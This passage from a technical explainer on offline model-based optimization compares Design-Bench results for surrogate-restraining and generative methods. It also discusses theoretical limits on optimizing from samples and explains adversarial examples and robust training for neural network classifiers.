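| Superconductor | Mixture of elements, 86 numbers | 21,263 | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
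| Ant | Robot body, 60 numbers | 25,009 | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | Robot body, 56 numbers | 25,009 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | Robot controller, 5,126 numbers | 3,200 | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

Naive optimization doesn't always fail. Plain ascent beat the best record on four of the eight problems, although its result on Hopper varied too much between runs for its lead there to mean much. Poor tuning may explain some earlier reports of failure. Trabucco and colleagues found that plain ascent worked reasonably well on most problems once they standardized the designs and outcomes and took longer steps in higher dimensions, though it remained sensitive to such choices and to the number of steps.

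Its successes partly fit the explanation. The TF Bind 8 dataset contains half of all possible sequences, so a search can hardly get far from the data. Kim and colleagues consider both TF Bind problems too easy to tell good methods from simple ones. The superconductor result is harder to trust because its oracle is itself a fitted model, a random forest, and Kim and colleagues warn that methods can exploit it. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it will give a plausible temperature even to a mixture that no chemist could make. A search may therefore leave the data without lowering its score.

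The failure is clearest on the Ant task, where the oracle is a physics simulation. Plain ascent started from the 128 best recorded designs. After 200 steps, the best of the 128 resulting designs scored 0.293, about half the score of the best starting design.

COMs beat the best record on all eight problems and beat plain ascent on six. In the 2021 paper, which used a slightly different set of seven problems, COMs averaged 0.985 and plain ascent 0.750. The runner-up, at 0.852, was also gradient ascent, but on the average prediction of several surrogates. Nearly all of COMs' lead over the runner-up comes from Ant and Hopper. The comparison with plain ascent also slightly favours COMs, because COMs searched for 50 steps while the benchmark ran plain ascent for 200, and plain ascent gets worse when it runs too long.

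Reporting only the best of 128 designs hides many poor ones. Trabucco and colleagues also report the median score in each batch, which on Hopper was 0.092 for plain ascent and 0.375 for COMs, far below the best record's 1.0. A designer who could test only one or two proposals would probably have done better to keep the old controller. COMs needed about 55 tests to come close to its best result on Hopper, and plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its own best result, which was lower.

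The gains on Ant and Hopper show that lowering the scores of designs found by ascent helps, but not how far those designs were from the recorded ones. The penalty would help just as much if the harmful designs were tiny alterations of recorded ones, like the adversarial examples that image classifiers mislabel. The 2021 paper compares its method to adversarial training, which is used to defend against such examples.

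### Other ways to restrain the surrogate

The easiest alternative is to train several surrogates and maximize the lowest of their predictions. This assumes that the surrogates will disagree outside the data, but surrogates of the same kind can extrapolate in the same way, as straight lines fitted to the same records would. In Design-Bench, using the lowest of five predictions raised the Ant score from 0.293 to 0.479, still below the best score in the dataset.

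NEMO, by Fu and Levine, measures how strongly the data constrain each prediction. Kim and colleagues describe the idea, which rests on a statistical tool called *normalized maximum likelihood*. For a proposed design $x$, the method adds a made-up record in which $x$ has the outcome $y$, refits the surrogate, and notes the probability $p_y$ that the refitted surrogate gives to $y$. It repeats this for each outcome on a fixed list and rescales the results to add up to 1:

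$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{p_y}{\sum_{y'}p_{y'}}$$

Near a real record, only outcomes close to the recorded one fit well. Far from the data, the surrogate can fit any made-up outcome, so all the possible outcomes are about equally likely. If they are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average there is 2, however steeply the original surrogate was rising, and the search gains nothing by going further. The method assumes that the surrogate fits false records poorly when they are near real ones. A network flexible enough to memorize a single odd record might fit almost any outcome even there. The method also has to train many models, while COMs trains one.

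RoMA, by Yu and colleagues, relies on *local smoothness*. It blurs the training data slightly, finds the small change to the surrogate's weights that does the most damage, and trains the surrogate to withstand it. During the search, it adjusts the surrogate again around the current design. This assumes that the true outcome also changes smoothly. The robot problems violate that assumption, and RoMA does badly on them. In the 2026 comparison by Qian and colleagues, it scored 0.430 on Ant and 0.767 on D'Kitty, below the best record on both.

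Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, also want a surrogate that withstands small changes to its weights, but they define the property directly. Let $\gamma$ be random noise added to the weights $\phi$, and let $c$ be a threshold. The surrogate's *sensitivity* is

$$\Pr_\gamma\Bigl(\bigl|\underset{D}{\mathrm{mean}}\,f_{\phi+\gamma}(x)-\underset{D}{\mathrm{mean}}\,f_\phi(x)\bigr|\ge c\Bigr)$$

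The surrogate's sensitivity is the chance that the noise shifts its average prediction by at least $c$. Training searches for the noise distribution that maximizes this sensitivity and adjusts the surrogate to lower it. Gradients can't pass directly through this probability, so a small extra network learns to predict which noise will cause a shift that large and supplies the gradients.

A designer can add this penalty to many existing methods, and Dao and colleagues report that it improved a range of them. The designer has to choose the threshold and the noise carefully, because a poor choice makes the sensitivity close to 0 or 1 for every surrogate. A more serious concern is that the formula averages over recorded designs, so it measures how stable the predictions are only where there are data. The hope is that a surrogate that is stable there will also behave better elsewhere.

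Another approach leaves the surrogate unchanged and monitors the designs. A *critic* is a classifier trained to distinguish recorded designs from those the search produces. The designer can stop the search when the critic separates the two easily, or penalize designs that look unlike the recorded ones. In a related method, Qi and colleagues train the surrogate to predict mediocre outcomes for designs that differ greatly from the recorded ones.

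Using a critic assumes that the surrogate is wrong about unfamiliar designs, but a design better than every record is usually somewhat unfamiliar too. Trabucco and colleagues describe this conflict as one of the central difficulties of the field, because the best designs tend to lie at the edge of the data, where a search that stays very close to typical records won't find them. A critic can detect that a design is different but not whether the difference is an improvement.

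### Learning to produce good designs

Generative methods learn what designs look like and then produce new ones. Kim and colleagues explain the attraction with Bayes' rule. For a wanted outcome $y$,

$$p(x\mid y)\propto p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The factor $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that design $x$ gives outcome $y$, which the surrogate estimates. The factor $p(x)$ measures how plausible the design itself is. Plain gradient ascent uses only the surrogate, so it can produce implausible designs, such as a robot with its legs on backwards.

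*Conditioning by adaptive sampling*, or CbAS, starts with a generative model of the recorded designs. It draws new designs from the model, giving more weight to those that the surrogate predicts are likely to exceed a threshold and less to those that the current model produces much more often than the original did. Then it retrains the model on the weighted designs and repeats. The first weighting moves the model towards high scores, while the second pulls it back towards the data.

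CbAS still depends on a surrogate, and as the generator drifts, its designs look less like the data the surrogate was trained on. A variant called *autofocusing* refits the surrogate each round, giving more weight to records that resemble the current designs. This helps only if such records exist. Once the generator has moved beyond the data, a few of the nearest records get most of the weight, so the surrogate is effectively fit to very little data.

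*Model inversion networks*, or MINs, learn the map from outcome to design. A generator takes a wanted outcome and some random numbers and produces a design. A second network learns to distinguish real pairs of designs and outcomes from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce pairs that the second network classifies as real. The designer then requests a high outcome, and an ordinary surrogate helps choose random numbers that give a design with that score. DDOM also maps outcomes to designs, but it uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a design in many small steps. At each step, it computes the update with and without the wanted outcome as an input and amplifies the difference.

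These methods avoid implausible designs, but like a surrogate, they have no examples beyond the best recorded outcome, so a generator asked for a higher one has to extrapolate. Qian and colleagues identify this as the main remaining difficulty for such methods. A straight line fitted backwards to the three records from earlier, from outcome to setting, shows the problem. For a target outcome of 4, the true maximum, the line returns a setting of 1.30, which actually gives 3.51. For a target of 12, it returns 3.94, which gives 0.23. The designer has avoided gradient ascent but still ended up in the same bad region, because the target was too ambitious and the records gave no sign of that.

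High dimensions cause a separate problem because the generator must first learn what a plausible design is. On Hopper, a design is the 5,126 weights of a small network, and the generators had only 3,200 examples to learn from. CbAS scored 0.141 and MINs 0.424, compared with 1.0 for the best record.

*Generative flow networks* learn to propose many designs instead of searching for a single maximum. They produce each design with a frequency proportional to the surrogate's score, so a design with twice the score appears twice as often. The proposals are therefore spread over many promising regions, and if the surrogate is badly wrong about one region, designs from the others can still succeed. This protects a designer who can test many proposals more than one who can test only a few.

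### How the methods compare now

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five of the Design-Bench problems in September 2026. Mean rank is a method's average place across the five problems, so lower is better. Here are their results for the methods described above that they tested, with scores on two contrasting problems.

| Method | Mean rank | Ant | Superconductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best record | – | 0.565 | 0.400 |
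| COMs | 10.3 | 0.916 | 0.460 |
| Plain ascent | 12.0 | 0.273 | 0.510 |
| MINs | 14.0 | 0.906 | 0.464 |
| DDOM | 15.8 | 0.908 | 0.452 |
| CbAS | 16.7 | 0.846 | 0.421 |
| RoMA | 20.1 | 0.430 | 0.494 |
| GABO (uses a critic) | 21.1 | 0.038 | 0.374 |

Plain ascent has a better mean rank than 14 of the other methods, including all three generative ones in the table. Across the five problems, it came 3rd on Superconductor, 6th on TF Bind 8 and 9th on TF Bind 10, but 20th on D'Kitty and 22nd on Ant. On the three problems where it ranked higher, either the search has little room to go wrong or the oracle may not detect its errors. On D'Kitty and Ant, which use a physics simulation, plain ascent made the best recorded designs worse.

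By contrast, COMs and the generative methods do far better than plain ascent on Ant and somewhat worse on Superconductor. This makes sense if restraint improves results where the surrogate is unreliable and worsens them where it is reliable. But the trade-off isn't fixed. A method called BDI, with a mean rank of 5.9, scored 0.963 on Ant and 0.508 on Superconductor. BDI also checks each proposal in reverse, by testing whether a model fitted to the proposal would predict the recorded results. Qian and colleagues' own method, which learns from plausible search paths, ranked first, with a mean rank of 3.1.

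For this ranking, Qian and colleagues took most of the older methods' scores from an earlier paper and reran only a few of those methods, including GABO. They did not include NEMO or the sensitivity penalty. The scores also depend on testing 128 designs and keeping the best. Kim and colleagues object more generally that a high final score on such benchmarks may come from a better surrogate, a better search or chance, and that the usual results don't distinguish between these causes.

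Most of these datasets are also much larger than a laboratory would have. Fadhel and colleagues measured how well a surrogate learned the slopes of a four-dimensional test function from up to 8,000 examples, and the error grew sharply when they used only a small fraction of them. Unusually, their own method, OptBias, prepares the surrogate for regions beyond the data. It fits a smooth statistical model to the records and uses it to generate many functions that behave like the real one near the data. It then follows each generated function toward higher and lower values, trains the surrogate on the resulting paths, and finally trains it on the few real records.

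Fadhel and colleagues report that their method finds better designs than existing methods when data are scarce. The gain depends on the invented functions resembling the real one where nobody has measured it, and in particular on good designs lying in a region where the true outcome varies smoothly.

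## How accurate the fitted model must be, and where

Restraining a surrogate outside the data does not determine how accurate it must be before a search can rely on it. Predicting new designs well on average is not always enough, because for some problems a surrogate can meet machine learning's standard definition of this even though no method could find a good design from the records used to fit it.

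The definition is *probably approximately correct* learning, or PAC learning. Suppose designs come at random from a distribution $D$. A class of functions is PAC learnable if some training method can produce, for any function $f$ in the class, a surrogate $\hat f$ with

$$\Pr\Bigl[\,\underset{x\sim D}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\bigl|\hat f(x)-f(x)\bigr|\le\epsilon\Bigr]\ge 1-\delta$$

"Probably" refers to $\delta$, the chance of an unlucky set of records, and "approximately" refers to $\epsilon$, the average error on new designs drawn from $D$. The number of records must grow at most polynomially in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the number of dimensions.

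The best design may be one that $D$ rarely produces, and errors on such designs hardly affect this average. If one design in a billion is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, a surrogate that always predicts 0 has an average error of one billionth. Failure is unsurprising in this example, because even someone with an oracle would struggle to find the good design. It is surprising when the function is easy to optimize once known.

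### Learnable and optimizable, but not from samples

*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) studies such a case, called *maximum coverage*. Suppose a phone company can build masts on $k$ of $n$ sites. Each mast reaches certain customers, and a customer within range of two masts counts once. If the company knows which customers each mast would reach, it can repeatedly add the mast that reaches the most new customers. This *greedy* method achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Coverage is also learnable in a sense close to PAC, meaning that a surrogate can come within any chosen percentage of the true coverage on nearly all new choices of sites from the same distribution.

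Yet Balkanski and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best coverage from polynomially many random records. In general, the guaranteed fraction must shrink at least as fast as about $n^{-1/5}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10% for 100,000 sites and 4% for ten million. If the number of customers is at most polynomial in $n$, they prove a limit of $2^{-\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$, where $\Omega$ hides a constant. This limit falls more slowly but still goes to zero. Both limits hold for every distribution of records and for methods with unlimited computing time, so better training can't remove them.

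The proof uses one good group of sites hidden among many bad ones. A simplified version has ten groups of 10,000 sites, and the company may build 10,000 masts. In the good group, each mast reaches 0.9 units of customers that no other mast reaches, plus 0.1 units that every other mast in the group also reaches. In a bad group, each mast reaches a random tenth of the same 10 units.

| Masts built in one group | Coverage, good group | Coverage, bad group |
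|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 10 |

Records with at most two masts from each group don't show which group is good. Building on the whole good group would reach 9,000 units. If each group is equally likely to be the good one, a company that can't tell them apart reaches at most about 990 on average, however it divides its masts.

To keep the records uninformative, the proof scatters the groups at random among a much larger number of *masking* sites. A small record therefore almost never contains more than a few sites from any one group. A large record contains enough masking sites to reach every customer, so its value doesn't depend on which group is good. The records may reveal which sites belong together, but not which group to choose. A surrogate that treated all the groups alike would predict nearly every new record correctly but be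 useless for choosing among them.

Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*, prove a similar result for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and therefore easy to minimize when known. The number of records needed for any non-trivial approximation can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if the function is PAC learnable. As Qian and colleagues state the bound, for some convex functions with values between 0 and 1, polynomially many records can't guarantee a value closer to the minimum than $1/2-o(1)$, where $o(1)$ vanishes as the dimension grows. The minimum again depends on a hidden grouping, here of the dimensions.

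These are worst-case results, so a real dataset may still be good enough to optimize from. If a choice is worth the sum of its elements' separate values, and each element appears in the records independently, the designer can estimate an element's value by comparing records with and without it. Balkanski and colleagues prove that this gives a nearly optimal choice. More detailed records can also help. Qian and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues in which each record lists who was reached, not just how many. Under some assumptions about the distribution, that work guarantees a fixed fraction of the best coverage.

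Rosenfeld and colleagues set the goal of competing with the best design in a random sample, rather than the best possible design. Learnability is necessary and sufficient for meeting this weaker goal. Average accuracy can therefore justify choosing from a pool of designs that resembles the records, but not searching the whole space.

A surrogate that was accurate everywhere would justify a full search. Balkanski and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's relative error is at most $1/n^2$ on every possible choice, the greedy method keeps its 63% guarantee, up to a vanishing loss. They also show that some problems can be solved with less accuracy. If a choice is worth only as much as its best element, the designer can't learn the values of poor elements from records of large choices, but can still find the best element. There are three proposals for a weaker condition that would still be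 enough.

### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

Qian and colleagues require accuracy only at the designs the optimizer evaluates while it runs on the surrogate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such design $x$ must satisfy

$$(1-\beta)\,f(x)\le\hat f(x)\le(1+\beta)\,f(x)$$

They call this *algorithm-dependent learnability* because different optimizers evaluate different designs. A greedy search for 10 elements out of 1,000 evaluates 9,955 of the more than $10^{23}$ possible sets.

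For functions like coverage, where extra elements never hurt but bring diminishing returns, they prove that greedy search on such a surrogate achieves at least this fraction of the best value:

$$\frac{c/k}{1-c\,(1-1/k)}\Bigl(1-c^k(1-1/k)^k\Bigr),\qquad c=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}$$

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of elements to choose grows.

| Elements to choose, $k$ | Guarantee with no error | Guarantee with 1% error |
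|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 59% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% |

The surrogate predicts the value of a whole set, but greedy search compares sets that differ by one element. In a set of 100 elements, a 1% error in the total is as large as the average contribution of one element. The relative error therefore has to be small compared with $1/k$ for a set of $k$ elements. No training method can achieve this from random records for every coverage function, because greedy search would then guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value, which the impossibility theorem rules out.

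Gradient descent needs accurate gradients instead of accurate values. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is within $\zeta$ of the true one at every point the search visits. If the true function is convex, its gradient is never larger than $G$, and the allowed region has diameter $R$, then the average of the points visited in $T$ steps has a value within

$$\frac{(G+\zeta)R}{\sqrt T}+\zeta R$$

of the minimum. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. This guarantee depends on convexity, so it doesn't cover a robot whose performance has many separate peaks.

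### Correct order instead of correct values

A surrogate that overestimates every design's outcome by 1,000 has a huge error but still ranks the best design first. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) start from this observation in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* and prove that a surrogate has the same maximizers as the true outcome if its score is a strictly increasing function of that outcome. However, this condition requires the surrogate to order every pair of designs correctly, including designs far from the data.

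To see which kind of accuracy matters in practice, they trained surrogates by five methods, eight times each. They compared each surrogate's squared error on high-scoring designs withheld from training with the quality of the design that gradient ascent found. They did the same with a ranking measure, which is the share of the surrogate's top $k$ designs that belong to the true top $k$, averaged over $k$. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that the more accurate surrogate always led to the better design.

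| Problem | Correlation, squared error | Correlation, ranking measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| TF Bind 8 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| TF Bind 10 | −0.57 | −0.09 |

The ranking measure predicts design quality better than squared error does on every problem, but it barely predicts it on two of them. On three problems, surrogates with smaller squared errors tended to lead to worse designs.

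Tan and colleagues then train the surrogate on random lists of 1,000 records with a ranking loss. Their best loss, ListNet, converts both the true outcomes and the surrogate's scores in a list to probabilities, proportional to $e^{y}$ for an outcome or score $y$, and penalizes the mismatch between them. This loss is smallest when each score equals the true outcome plus a constant, so the surrogate still learns differences in value as well as order, but the best records in each list now count most.

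They also cite a bound on how much the ranking loss can rise on new lists. The bound covers linear models and lists drawn from the training distribution, but their surrogate is a neural network and the search leaves that distribution.

To address the change of distribution, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, bound the surrogate's *ranking error*, the probability that it fails to score a random near-optimal design above a random worse one. Their upper bound is the sum of the error on training pairs, terms for the surrogate's complexity and the number of records, and a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs of near-optimal and worse designs. If the loss changes smoothly with the designs, the mismatch term grows with the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the data. More records of the same kind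 need not reduce the mismatch term.

The conclusion that ranking has a better guarantee than ordinary regression comes from an uneven comparison. The proof for regression assumes that half the training data come from near-optimal designs, which removes the mismatch that the ranking bound has to include. Both results are also only upper bounds on error, so the method with the smaller bound may not have the smaller error.

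A more basic problem is that the ranking error is an average. Suppose 1% of a million designs are near-optimal, and the surrogate ranks every design correctly except one terrible design, which it puts first. Its ranking error is about one in a million, but a search for the highest score will choose that design. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out how the search behaves.

### Matching gradients

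Gradient ascent never uses the surrogate's values, only its slopes. Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, compare $m$ steps of ascent on the surrogate with $m$ steps on the true function from the same start. If the true function's slope never exceeds $\ell$ and changes at a rate of at most $\mu$, the difference between the two final outcomes is at most

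$$m\,\eta\,\ell\,(1+\eta\mu)^{m-1}\;\max_x\bigl\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\hat f(x)\bigr\|$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step adds a new error, and the factor $(1+\eta\mu)^{m-1}$ allows for earlier errors to grow. The maximum covers the whole input space, so this condition is much stricter than accuracy along one path.

The bound can also be very loose. In the earlier example with three records, the true outcome was $4x-x^2$ and the surrogate was a line with slope 3. Over settings from 0 to 4, the largest gradient error is 7, and the bound for six steps is 118. The actual difference is 3.99, because ascent on the true function reaches a true outcome of almost 4, while ascent on the surrogate ends at a true outcome of 0.

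The records contain no gradients, so Hoang and colleagues use the fact that adding up the slope along a line gives the change in value between its ends. For two records $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$, training reduces

$$\Bigl(y'-y-(x'-x)^\top\!\int_0^1\nabla\hat f\bigl(x+t(x'-x)\bigr)\,dt\Bigr)^2$$

The integral term equals $\hat f(x')-\hat f(x)$ by the same fact, so apart from the numerical approximation of the integral, the loss only compares differences in value. It doesn't directly constrain slopes at right angles to the lines between records, or beyond the ends of those lines. The method, MATCH-OPT, applies this loss to sequences of records with rising outcomes and adds the usual squared error.

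In a 44-dimensional test, MATCH-OPT estimated gradients better than ordinary regression when the test points came from a different distribution than the training data. But that distribution was narrower and had the same centre, so the test doesn't show what happens when a search moves outward from the training data.

### What Design-Bench can show

Qian and colleagues turn the idea of path accuracy into a method called UGTL, which works as follows.

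1. Start at a low-scoring record and move repeatedly to a nearby one that scores at least about as well as the best so far, favouring moves that follow the average gradient of ten surrogates. When the surrogates disagree, choose more randomly.
2. Keep the half of these paths that improve most, and train a diffusion model to generate whole paths that end at a requested outcome.
3. Give the model the first half of a real path and request an ending at least 30% better than the best record.
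4. Take the generated designs that the surrogates score highest, sort them into 128 clusters, and propose the top one from each.

UGTL came first among 25 methods in the Design-Bench comparison described earlier, with an average rank of 3.1. The ranking method of Tan and colleagues came second with 4.8, and MATCH-OPT averaged 8.7. The comparison also includes DAR, a method by Lyu and colleagues that trains mainly on pairs of one high-scoring and one lower-scoring record. The scores for DAR and the ranking method come from the papers that introduced those methods.

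| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best record | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Plain ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| UGTL (path) | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 |
| ListNet (ranking) | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.517 | 0.981 | 0.670 |
| DAR (ranking) | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.506 | 0.988 | 0.686 |
| MATCH-OPT (gradients) | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.655 |

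DAR was not among the 25 methods, and it outscores UGTL on three of the five problems, though many of these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. UGTL's first place is therefore weak evidence about whether path accuracy is a better goal than correct ranking.

It is also weak evidence for the theory. Qian and colleagues call the connection "motivational rather than a formal implication", and they don't report how accurate their surrogates were along the generated paths. The clustering step, which is unrelated to path accuracy, improved the average score on all five problems. In a more relevant experiment, they put UGTL's paths into three older methods without changing anything else, and scores rose in 13 of 15 cases. Better training paths evidently help, but perhaps because they show the model what improvement looks like, whether or not its predictions are accurate.

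When Tan and colleagues replaced squared error with ListNet, a ranking loss, in plain gradient ascent and changed nothing else, the score on the Ant task rose only from 0.273 to 0.280. Their full method, which also uses gradient ascent, scored 0.949, so most of the gain must come from how they built the lists, rescaled the scores or set up the search.

### The path depends on the surrogate

A designer can't list the designs on which a surrogate must be accurate before training it, because the surrogate determines which designs the search visits and which rank highest. Retraining the surrogate can change both. Checking its accuracy on the newly visited designs requires real tests, which the offline setting rules out.

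The line fitted to three records ranks them correctly, and gradient matching would give it the same slope of 3. Neither check reveals that the search will end at a setting of 4, where the true outcome is 0. If the designer could test that setting and refit the line to all four records, the slope would become −0.27. Six steps from the best record would then lead the other way, to a setting of 0.73 and an outcome of 2.38, still worse than the best record's 3. A parabola would fit all four records and find the true peak, but only because the true outcome is also a parabola.

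## Third explanation: tiny meaningless changes can move a network's output

A neural network can be badly wrong even very close to its data, whereas the straight line fitted to three records goes badly wrong only after the search has moved well past them. For almost any photograph that an ordinary image classifier labels correctly, a search can find an imperceptible change that makes the classifier give a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers call the changed photograph an *adversarial example*. If a surrogate for molecules or activations has the same weakness, a search can raise a design's score while barely changing the design.

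### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in the image classifiers of the time. They took an image $x$, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for a small change $r$ by minimizing

$$c\,|r|+\mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l)$$

The loss is small when the network gives the label $l$, and $c$ sets the penalty for a larger change. The search for $r$ uses gradients, as does the search for a design.

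They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. For AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, the changes averaged about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and the network labelled the altered images "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size, since the network still classified about half the digits correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hard for people to read.

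Szegedy and colleagues also split the digits in two and trained one network on each half. They made adversarial examples for the first network and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The second network got 43% of these wrong, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same size. So the weakness does not come only from quirks of one training set. They suggested that adversarial examples might be rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals.

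### Ten thousand small pushes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes a simpler explanation that needs only a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each input may change by at most $\epsilon$, the output rises most when all inputs with positive weights go up by $\epsilon$ and all those with negative weights go down by $\epsilon$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output then rises by $\epsilon m n$.

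In a linear model with 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, an aligned change shifts every input in the direction that raises the output. If each shift is 0.01, the output rises by $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1$. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.01\times0.01=0.01$. If the inputs themselves vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the output also has a standard deviation of 1, so changing each input by a hundredth of its usual spread can move the output by its full usual spread. Someone who tested the model with random changes would think it very stable, but gradient ascent makes aligned changes.

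Many neural networks consist of linear pieces, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single linear step is enough to fool them. They computed the gradient of the network's loss once and moved every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raised the loss. With $\epsilon=0.25$ on handwritten digits, which people could still read, one network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The errors continued over a long stretch in the same direction, which is evidence against the idea that they occur only in rare pockets. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found a single change that fools a network on most natural images and also works on other networks. A steering vector is similar in form, since people use the same one for many prompts.

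Averaging several networks gave little protection. An ensemble of twelve misclassified 91.1% of digits when the changes targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when they targeted only one member. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so they have similar weaknesses. A designer who searches the average or minimum of several surrogates faces the same problem.

### Patterns that do predict the label

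The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why training gives weight to details that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that those details carry real information about the label. They tested this as follows.

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
2. Change the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
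3. Record its label as "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In a second version, they replaced the random choice with a fixed rule that, for example, relabeled every dog as a cat. The visible animal was then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the animal's appearance would do worse than chance on ordinary photographs.

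| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Even with the fixed rule, the new classifier did much better than that, so it learned something true about cats from changes that people can't see. Some visible information may leak into the randomly relabelled set, but Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh that found only a small effect. They also acknowledge that not all adversarial examples work this way, because Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful.

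A surrogate can therefore predict new records well and still be a poor target for optimization. In ordinary photographs, the faint pattern is correlated with cats. But a search can add the pattern to a photograph of a dog, which raises the "cat" score even though the photograph still shows a dog. Testing the surrogate on more ordinary photographs won't expose the problem, because the pattern predicts the label in those too.

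### Robust training

The usual defence is *robust* or *adversarial training*, which fits the network to the worst small change of each training input:

$$\min_\phi\;\underset{D}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\mathrm{loss}\bigl(f_\phi(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)$$

The inner search finds the change $\delta$ that increases the loss the most, and the outer search adjusts the weights $\phi$ to reduce that loss. The changed input keeps its old label $y$, on the assumption that a tiny change doesn't alter the right answer. Conservative surrogates have no such label for the designs their inner search finds, so training only lowers those designs' scores.

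Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by including such examples in its training. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

An example with two measurements shows what robust training changes. The first measurement averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative, but a change of only 0.2 moves the second measurement from one class's average to the other's. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. As with the weak knob, the sensitivity comes from dividing by a small number, in this case the second measurement's variance of 0.01.

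For data like these, Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training, in a slightly simplified form, replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2+\tfrac1\lambda+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\sigma^2+\tfrac14\sigma^4}$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the size of the changes the classifier has to withstand. The new value is never below $1/\lambda$, so robust training works much like damping. With $1/\lambda=0.1$, the two classifiers compare as follows.

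| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on first measurement | 1 | 0.84 |
| Weight on second measurement | 10 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 86% |
| Accuracy after the worst change of up to 0.2 in each measurement | 44% | 76% |

The robust classifier is less accurate on unchanged data because it makes little use of an informative measurement.

### Searching for an image

A search can also start without a real image and look for the image a classifier scores highest for a class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this with gradient ascent and with evolutionary search. They produced *fooling images*, which are meaningless to people but which classifiers labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. For example, a classifier labelled an image that looked like television static as a lion.

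Researchers run a similar search to see what a part of a network responds to. *MAGIC* (2022) explains that producing a natural-looking picture from an ordinary classifier, as Google's DeepDream did, requires *regularizers*, which are added terms that favour natural-looking images. The picture therefore depends partly on the regularizers, and it can look sensible even though the classifier alone would have scored static just as highly.

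Robust training changes the result of the search. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that changing an image to raise a robust classifier's score for a class adds visible features of that class, while the same procedure on an ordinary classifier makes imperceptible, meaningless changes. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used one robust classifier per dataset to generate images, fill in missing parts and sharpen blurry pictures by using gradients to maximize class scores. This is encouraging evidence that the same simple search on a surrogate can give far better designs once the surrogate has been trained to ignore tiny changes.

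Calling these changes "meaningless" is slightly too strong, even for ordinary classifiers. When *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes computed from several networks, frog shapes appeared. Each network's change apparently contained part of a recognizable pattern, hidden under noise specific to that network.

### Many features in few dimensions

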